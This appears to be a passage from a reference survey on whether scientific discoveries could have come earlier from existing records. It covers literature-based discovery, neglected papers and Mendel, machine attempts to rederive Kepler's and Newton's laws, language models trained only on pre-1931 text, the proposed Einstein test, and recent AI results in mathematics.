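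Wars and political divisions have separated groups of scientists who started with much the same knowledge. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Clancy describes a study of article titles in which the two sides' topics grew less alike each year until the war ended. This is only indirect evidence about discoveries, because war also changes what governments want scientists to study.

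The Cold War provides a clearer example. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. When contact with the Soviet Union became easier, Americans learned that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on such problems. A mathematical proof requires no measurements, so the Americans could only have been missing ideas.

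### Swanson's fish oil

Swanson's suggestion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease also had support in the existing literature. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on software for finding such links, describes how he reached it. Reports on the disease led him to two properties of blood, its viscosity and the stiffness of its red cells. He then looked through articles on these properties whose titles did not mention the disease, and found fish oil there.

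In this A–B–C reasoning, the disease (A) involves a property of blood (B), and fish oil (C) changes that property. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that Swanson, who was not a physician, also linked magnesium with migraine. A clinical trial, described in the first part of this reference, later gave some support to his idea about fish oil.

The inference looks easy once someone has pointed to fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* later tested how easily a program could have found it. The paper ranked the things that the literature connected indirectly with Raynaud's disease by how many links they shared with it, and fish oil came 1,025th. In the ranking for migraine, magnesium came 166th. The paper notes that Swanson had not found his links by this kind of open search.

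*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986, when Swanson published. Fish oil ranked 141st when the program used all 1,852 linking concepts. A trained classifier and a filter for relevant types of concept cut these to 47, and with a different ranking rule fish oil rose to 45th. The researchers already knew which answer they hoped to see near the top. Even so, a laboratory working down the list would have had to test 44 other candidates first, so the literature was enough to propose fish oil but not to select it.

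Language models can now read scientific articles as well as count the terms they share. In 2025 Google tested its AI co-scientist system on how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread among many species of bacteria. The system proposed that they take tails from different viruses. A team at Imperial College London had already found this in the laboratory but had not published it. However, the system's input included a 2023 paper in which the team described such DNA using viral tails, which was part of the answer.

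The same year, FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, reported that its system Robin had proposed using a glaucoma drug, ripasudil, to treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The drug had the desired effect on cells in a dish. Robin had used results from earlier laboratory tests that people ran at its suggestion, so it was not working from a fixed dataset.

### Papers that slept for decades

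Researchers call a paper that others ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite a *sleeping beauty*. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they calculated:

(citations on the line − actual citations) / (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

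A paper's score is the sum of these figures. If its citations rise steadily, it scores zero. If nobody cites it until the fiftieth year after publication, when 100 papers do, it scores 2,450, enough for a place in the top 15. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers.

A 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces had the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. A 1958 paper describing a method for making graphite oxide ranked second, and its citations took until 2007 to do the same. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80 per cent received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. This fits Swanson's view that useful knowledge is often published where the people who need it do not look.

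But some papers are rarely cited for decades because few people have a use for them yet. The graphite oxide recipe, published in 1958, became popular after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, because it offered a way to make similar sheets in bulk. Few people had any use for such sheets in 1958. Most of the other papers in the top 15 also describe methods, materials or formulas that a new field could use, rather than theories that scientists at the time should have accepted.

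Searching neglected papers at random would also be slow. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty.

### Mendel and premature discovery

Mendel's 1866 paper on peas is the most famous case of neglect. He grew thousands of plants over about eight years rather than working from existing records. In one count of 7,324 seeds, 5,474 were round and 1,850 were wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. That sample was large enough to reliably distinguish three to one from two to one, while Darwin's sample of 125 snapdragons was too small.

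In 1900, 34 years after Mendel's paper, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak published similar results within a few months of each other. The timing suggests that something had changed, though historians doubt that all three worked out Mendel's law without help from the paper.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed an explanation in 1972. He called a discovery *premature* if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. In 1866 nobody knew of anything in a cell that behaved like Mendel's hereditary factors. By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes divide and knew that eggs and sperm carry half the usual number, which made Mendel's paired factors much easier to believe.

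Critics objected that people can recognise a premature discovery only after it has turned out to be right. Stent offered examples from his own time, including reports that animals could acquire memories from other animals' nucleic acids. Later experiments did not support those reports. A claim with no connection to accepted knowledge may be ahead of its time or wrong, and Stent's definition does not help to tell which.

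The historian Robert Olby raised a different objection in 1979, arguing that Mendel was mainly studying hybrids and whether they could give rise to new species, and that later geneticists read their own theory of heredity into his paper. If so, Mendel's contemporaries did not ignore a general theory of heredity, because he had not clearly offered one. They also had some reason to doubt that his ratios applied widely, because Mendel himself got different results with hawkweeds. Biologists later learned that hawkweeds often produce seeds without fertilisation.

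Mendel's data and main idea were both available in 1866. In explaining the delay, Stent and Olby both say that other biologists had little reason to connect Mendel's work with their own. It isn't clear that more pea experiments or further insight from Mendel would have changed that.

### Waiting times for the main cases

People often disagree about which piece of data a theory needed, so this table lists a late and an early starting point for each main case in this reference, with waits in whole years.

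| Theory or result | Late starting point | Wait | Early starting point | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's first two laws, 1605 | Last opposition of Mars, 1604 | 1 | Last sighting in his test, 1595 | 10 |
| Kepler's third law, 1619 | Brahe's last year on Hven, 1597 | 22 | Copernicus's distances, 1543 | 76 |
| Universal gravitation, 1687 | Comet of 1680–81 | 6 | Jupiter's moons, 1610 | 77 |
| Natural selection, 1838 | Gould's report on the birds, 1837 | 1 | Malthus's essay, 1798 | 40 |
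| Metals in the Sun, 1859 | Kirchhoff's flame tests, 1859 | 0 | Fraunhofer's map, 1817 | 42 |
| Periodic table, 1869 | Cannizzaro's weights, 1860 | 9 | Compounds known in 1844 | 25 |
| Balmer's formula, 1885 | Ångström's wavelengths, 1868 | 17 | The same | 17 |
| Planck's quantum, 1900 | Rubens's measurements, 1900 | 0 | The same | 0 |
| Bohr's atom, 1913 | The nucleus, 1911 | 2 | Balmer's formula, 1885 | 28 |
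| General relativity, 1915 | Newcomb's figure for Mercury, 1882 | 33 | Le Verrier's figure, 1859 | 56 |
| Linear B, 1952 | Pylos tablets in print, 1951 | 1 | First tablets at Knossos, 1900 | 52 |
| Double helix, 1953 | MRC report reaches Crick, 1953 | 0 | Photograph 51, 1952 | 1 |
| Cosmic background, 1965 | Penzias and Wilson's excess, 1964 | 1 | Cyanogen lines, 1941 | 24 |

For the same events, the median wait is one year from the late starting points and 28 years from the early ones. The shorter wait suggests that measurements were usually missing, and the longer one suggests that ideas were. The early date is misleading for the Sun's chemistry, which needed Kirchhoff's flame tests, but easier to defend for the cosmic background, where the missing step was to connect two published results.

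This choice does not make much difference to some rows. Planck's quantum, the double helix and Kepler's first two laws came after waits of at most ten years, while the waits for Balmer's formula, Kepler's third law and general relativity were at least 17 years. Balmer's formula and the third law only summarise a few published numbers, whereas general relativity took so long partly because other theories had to come first.

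Brian Potter asked a similar question about a wide range of inventions, using Anthropic's Claude to examine them. According to Marginal Revolution, he concluded that most could not have come earlier, and that people usually invent useful technologies soon after they become possible. This favours the view that some necessary input is usually missing. But his result depends on a judgment about what each invention required, and the waiting times in the table depend on the same kind of judgment.

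### The theories nobody remembers

The table's more serious bias is that it contains only successes. People drew many wrong theories from the same records, and no one at the time could have known which theories historians would later celebrate. In 1596 Kepler used Copernicus's distances, which could have given him his third law, to argue that the five regular solids fit between the orbits of the six planets.

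In the eighteenth century Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised another pattern in the planets' distances. Taking the Earth's distance from the Sun as 1, the distances from Venus outwards are roughly:

0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, for n = 0, 1, 2, …

Titius's rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, gives 0.7 for Venus, 1.0 for the Earth and 1.6 for Mars, all close to the real values. It also gives 2.8, where there was a gap until astronomers found the asteroid Ceres in 1801, and 19.6 for the next planet after Saturn, close to the actual 19.2 for Uranus. The rule therefore roughly predicted the distances of two bodies that were unknown when Titius proposed it. But it gives 38.8 for the next planet, and Neptune is at 30.1.

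In 1801, the Titius-Bode rule for planetary distances looked at least as well supported as Balmer's formula did in 1885. Further study of the distances known then could not have shown that the rule would fail for Neptune. If it had worked for Neptune too, the table would probably include it as a long-delayed discovery that shows how much people can find in old data.

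## Machines given historical or simulated data

With machines, researchers can keep the data fixed, change the program or its assumptions, and compare the results. This is a version of an experiment that nobody can run on historical scientists, such as repeating 1605 with someone else in Kepler's place to see what they would have made of the same records.

### BACON and its tidy data

The best-known early attempt was BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues began writing in the late 1970s. BACON searched for combinations of quantities that stay constant. It divided one column of numbers by another if the two rose together, and multiplied them if one rose while the other fell.

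These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law. The table takes the Earth's distance D and period P as 1:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A program can find Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the sun (D) and their orbital periods (P). D and P rise together, so the program divides them to get D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

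The sociologist Harry Collins objected that people had already cleaned the data by picking out the two quantities that matter and removing most of the errors. With the less accurate distances in Copernicus's book, the last column runs from 0.80 for Mercury to 1.02 for Jupiter. BACON would accept those values as constant only if it were set to ignore differences of more than 10 per cent, and that setting would also let it accept wrong formulas.

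### The orbit of Mars, with hints

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, searches for formulas that fit a set of data. It looks for symmetries that split a problem into smaller ones, and returns a list of formulas ranging from short and approximate to long and accurate. Using simulated data, it recovered a hundred equations that appear in Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

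Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning From Data to Mars and Beyond with AI Feynman*, tried it on the Rudolphine Tables, which Kepler published in 1627. The program had to express the distance r of Mars from the Sun in terms of an angle θ. Without hints, its most accurate answer was a cubic:

r = 0.02θ³ − 0.09θ² − 0.01θ + 1.67

This fits the half-circle that the table covers. Over a full circle, however, the printed coefficients would leave Mars about 1.8 times as far from the Sun as it started. The researchers then gave the program the sine and cosine of the angle, which repeat after each circle, and it found an ellipse:

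r = 1 / (0.6624 − 0.0613 cos θ)

The eccentricity is 0.0925, close to the modern value of 0.0934. Telling the program to avoid exponentials and logarithms shortened the search, but the program still needed the first hint to find the ellipse.

Kepler calculated the tables by assuming that Mars moves around the Sun in an ellipse. Khoo and colleagues thought he had assumed only that it moves around the Sun in a plane. His rule for an ellipse, distance = r(1 + e cos x), with r = 1.52350 and his own eccentricity of 0.09264, gives 1.59407 at 60 degrees and 1.51857 at 92 degrees, exactly as printed. The program therefore recovered a formula from values that Kepler had calculated with it.

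A second attempt started from Mars as seen from the Earth. In *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues used positions that NASA had calculated for 1601 and 1602 instead of Brahe's. They also included the apparent widths of Mars and the Sun, which give their distances, so the program did not have to work out distances from directions, the hardest part of Kepler's problem. Brahe could not have measured the width of Mars, which never exceeds about 25 arcseconds. When the program could choose its viewpoint, most of its best formulas put the Sun at the centre, but it produced a clear ellipse only after the researchers had fixed the Sun there, flattened the orbit into a plane and adjusted the inputs again. The two final versions had eccentricities of 0.0997 and 0.0831, both less accurate than the value Kepler got from Brahe's poorer data.

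People can also help a program by choosing among its answers. *From Kepler to Newton*, which worked from Kepler's 28 positions of Mars, reports that r³ω² is constant, where ω is the planet's angular speed. The researchers chose this formula from a list because it improved accuracy most for its length. They interpreted it as an inverse-square acceleration, and said that people still had to supply the concept of force. But on a single orbit Kepler's second law keeps r²ω constant, so r³ω² is about 20 per cent larger at Mars's nearest point to the Sun than at its farthest. Someone who didn't know Kepler's third law would have had less reason to settle on this formula.

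### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, learn to predict the next item in a sequence rather than search for formulas. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, leaving out the planets' pull on one another, and recorded where the planets were every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on these records. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

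To find out what the transformer had learned, the researchers gave it small new tasks and looked at how it tended to extrapolate from examples, which is called its inductive bias. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A transformer that had learned those laws should treat two systems alike when these quantities are alike. Across the 100 tasks, it often treated similar systems differently and different systems alike.

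The researchers next trained it to predict the force on each planet. Even in our own solar system, with 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, its predictions were poor. They then repeated the training on 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits, to express the predicted force in terms of the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. The right answer is m₁m₂/r². Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including:

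cos(cos(2.19m₁))

sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five do not contain the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure returned Newton's law every time.

Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule, which is probably what happened here, so these formulas should not be taken as five theories of gravity. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the comparison model had the masses and the transformer did not. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about that mass, because all bodies fall alike. Still, a transformer that had learned how gravity weakens with distance should have shown that relationship.

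A more basic explanation is that the transformer didn't need forces to predict the orbits. The simulation included no pull between planets, so every orbit was an ellipse, which Kepler's laws predict as well as Newton's do. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks often reconstructed the board wrongly, but well enough to work out which moves were legal, which was all their training required.

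### Two past positions instead of a hundred

In a 2026 paper also called *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues at Stanford looked for the cause of this failure, starting with how the transformer received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code. Nothing in the codes showed that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, so the transformer had to learn the layout of space from examples. It only partly succeeded, since the best linear estimate of position from its codes had an R² of 0.86. Finer bins made the layout harder to learn, and in small tests, going from 64 bins to 1,024 took about 25 times as much data to get an equally good map.

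Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead of bins. At first, each small error fed into the next prediction, and the predicted planets soon fell into the Sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. It then predicted orbits better than the best version with bins at every dataset size they tried.

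Given 100 past positions, the network used a method like Kepler's. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When they restricted the network to two past positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

The formula for the falling apple's acceleration shows why. Over a short interval t, the next position is approximately:

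r₃ = 2r₂ − r₁ + at²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. Two neighbouring positions show little of the ellipse, so the simplest way to improve on the straight line is to calculate the acceleration a. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Using one mass also avoided the problem of unknown masses, which had complicated the earlier test.

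The same simulated orbits led to Kepler's account or Newton's, depending on how much of the past the researchers let the network use. They tried limiting it to two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two. Someone who did not know the answer would probably have kept the longer history, because it gave more accurate predictions. The network does not output an equation, so the researchers also had to know about forces to look for them inside it.

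Vafa and colleagues cite a result in learning theory that shows why a learner must make some assumptions. If every possible pattern is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other. Suppose records show the positions of eight switches out of ten. Four arrangements of the other two fit the records perfectly, and a learner can prefer one only by assuming something. Even an ideal reasoner watching Yudkowsky's falling apple needs an assumption, such as the preference for short programs in Solomonoff induction. One reasoner may therefore be better than another because its assumptions suit the world better, and it could have learned those assumptions from earlier data. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data with a neural network that had his laws of motion built in.

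### Language models trained only on old text

Some researchers now try to limit a machine to the written knowledge of an earlier period. Telling a modern language model to act as if it had an earlier cut-off date does not reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The alternative is to train a new model on old text alone.

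In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. So far they have mainly tested programming, which did not exist in 1930. Given a few examples, talkie sometimes wrote a correct one-line program. Its best result was turning a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it, by changing a plus sign to a minus.

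Michael Hla trained a smaller model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900. Hla prompted it about the problems in physics that led to quantum theory and relativity, and reported partial successes. These are hard to interpret because the grading was weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from responses written by a modern language model. An answer that resembles the physics of 1905 could have come from those responses.

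Luo's team built TypewriterLM, trained on text that ends in 1913, and tried to prevent *leakage*, in which later knowledge gets into a model. They took its training answers from old documents and limited them to words in the source passage and a short list of common words. TypewriterLM still described the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to a library catalogue that dated some journals by the year of their first issue, which let later volumes into the training text. Talkie similarly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936.

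Measured leakage was low. Even by a generous standard, neither model could describe more than 1 per cent of the later events in the test. But a rediscovery experiment needs a stricter limit on leakage than a history quiz does, because a single article about relativity in the training data could reveal the answer.

The models are also weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25 per cent:

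| Model | Cut-off | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions (%) | Harder questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Part of the gap comes from the questions' modern wording. On a separate test of common sense, rewriting the questions in old-fashioned English raised the scores of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM by about four points each and lowered Qwen's by twelve. But Qwen3-4B is itself small and far behind the best current models. If a model that barely beats guessing on school science fails to find relativity, that is very weak evidence about what a stronger reasoner could do with the same books.

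The training texts also differ from the books Einstein had. About 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and 0.13 per cent comes from a collection of Royal Society papers. Both TypewriterLM and talkie were trained mainly on English text, while Planck, Minkowski and Einstein published mostly in German. Adding other languages would help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, which should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

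Researchers can also avoid the problem by inventing the physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests the strongest current models in imaginary worlds. The study was preregistered, two judges graded each answer, and people audited the results. These steps also address the weak grading.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is now known as the Einstein test. Benrimoh and colleagues took up the idea in 2026, as did the science writer Philip Ball in a feature for *Nature*. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests a version with an earlier cutoff, in which a model receives everything known up to 1905 and has to find special relativity.

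The cut-off date of a model's training data greatly affects how hard it is for the model to arrive at general relativity. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that acceleration is equivalent to gravity, and the mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. A model with a 1911 cut-off would start with his main physical insight and have to do the work that occupied him from 1912 to 1915. A 1906 cut-off would be a much harder test because the model would also have to find that insight.

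It would be hard to grade a model on whether it had rediscovered special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had published most of the theory's equations by 1905, including one for a quantity t′ that depends on an observer's motion. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Poincaré treated t′ as fictitious, while Einstein took it to be simply the time. A model could produce the right equation by copying Lorentz, and examiners would have to decide whether it understood what the equation means.

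People testing these models would also need to count the wrong answers. If a model wrote 1,000 theories of gravity and one of them was general relativity, it would have proposed that theory without selecting it. Testers today would recognise general relativity at once, but a physicist in 1915 would have had to pick it out from the other 999.

One episode is a small sample. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt et al., 2026) cites other advances in physics that could serve as tests. In 1950 Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau published a theory of superconductivity, and in 1959 Lev Gor'kov derived it from a deeper theory of how electrons behave in metals. An examiner could ask a model to propose the 1950 theory, or give it both theories and ask it to derive the 1950 theory from the deeper one.

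### Whether a language model can make the jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects current language models to fail the test. Zahavy's argument begins with Einstein's 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. Einstein drew experience at the bottom of a page and the axioms of a theory at the top, and said that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms, only an intuitive jump.

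Zahavy divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many examples, and abduction guesses at an explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks language models do well at the first two, but general relativity needed the third. Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little error to reduce. It might well have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan instead of changing the geometry of space. Deduction could not have helped either, because it needs axioms to start from.

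Zahavy thinks Einstein got his axioms by imagining what a person in an accelerating box would feel, and that a model trained on text cannot do this because it has no experience of the physical world. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes letting AI systems act inside realistic simulated worlds. Zahavy also concedes that a current model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. If so, such a model might pass Hassabis's version of the test, since one of those assumptions had been published by 1907.

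*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes this supposed limit as still debated, because laboratory tests have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses that Google's AI co-scientist generated. Those hypotheses were much smaller advances than general relativity, and in the best-known case the system's input included part of the answer. The results show that language models can propose explanations, but do not establish that the models can propose new foundations for physics.

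The claim that Einstein had no error to work from is also too strong. He could see on paper that the repaired versions of Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with his belief that all bodies fall alike, and he started from that conflict. Zahavy accepts that a model could find such contradictions in the literature, but argues that finding a contradiction is different from resolving it.

*The Industrialization of Research* makes the related objection that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon a basic concept. But a program can try giving up assumptions one after another. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted his theory of gravity to meet, which gives only 2⁷ = 128 subsets to check. An unstated assumption is much harder to give up, and most physicists before 1905 had not thought to state that all observers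 share the same time.

Simulated worlds may not work as Zahavy hopes. If programmers write the physics, a system exploring the simulation can discover only what they put in. If the simulator learns from videos, they probably never show an accelerating box in empty space, so how it continues the scene depends on its inductive bias. Zahavy's paper gives reasons to expect failure but reports no experiments that test for it.

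### Problems that need no new observations

Mathematics avoids the main handicap of a fixed dataset, since a proof needs no measurement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

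Another result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables to satisfy a set of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and had built many other results on this assumption. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI disproved the assumption with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic reported its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that a Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

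These results are good evidence that language models can do more than rearrange known ideas, because an algorithm that nobody had thought of is a new idea. They are weaker evidence that a model could find new physics in old records, because a physicist with ten theories that fit the same records needs another measurement to choose between them. In mathematics, checking the proof is enough to identify a correct answer, so it does little harm if a model makes no progress on nine problems out of ten.

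Some questions about the world can be settled almost as firmly as a theorem. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a way of securing messages, depend on published numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Others searched for a joke phrase that would produce the seeds, because an agency employee remembered that there had been one.

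In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that a Claude model had found the source of the curves' seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less likely. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

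The seeds had been public for about 26 years, and nobody needed a new measurement to explain them. They were also long enough to confirm the explanation. Each seed has 160 bits. Someone who tried every second in a twenty-year period as a starting point would test about 2²⁹ values, so the probability that a wrong generator would match a seed by luck is about:

2²⁹ / 2¹⁶⁰ = 1/2¹³¹

Besides the seeds, the solver had to know what kinds of random number generator programmers used in the 1990s, and that knowledge came from other records.
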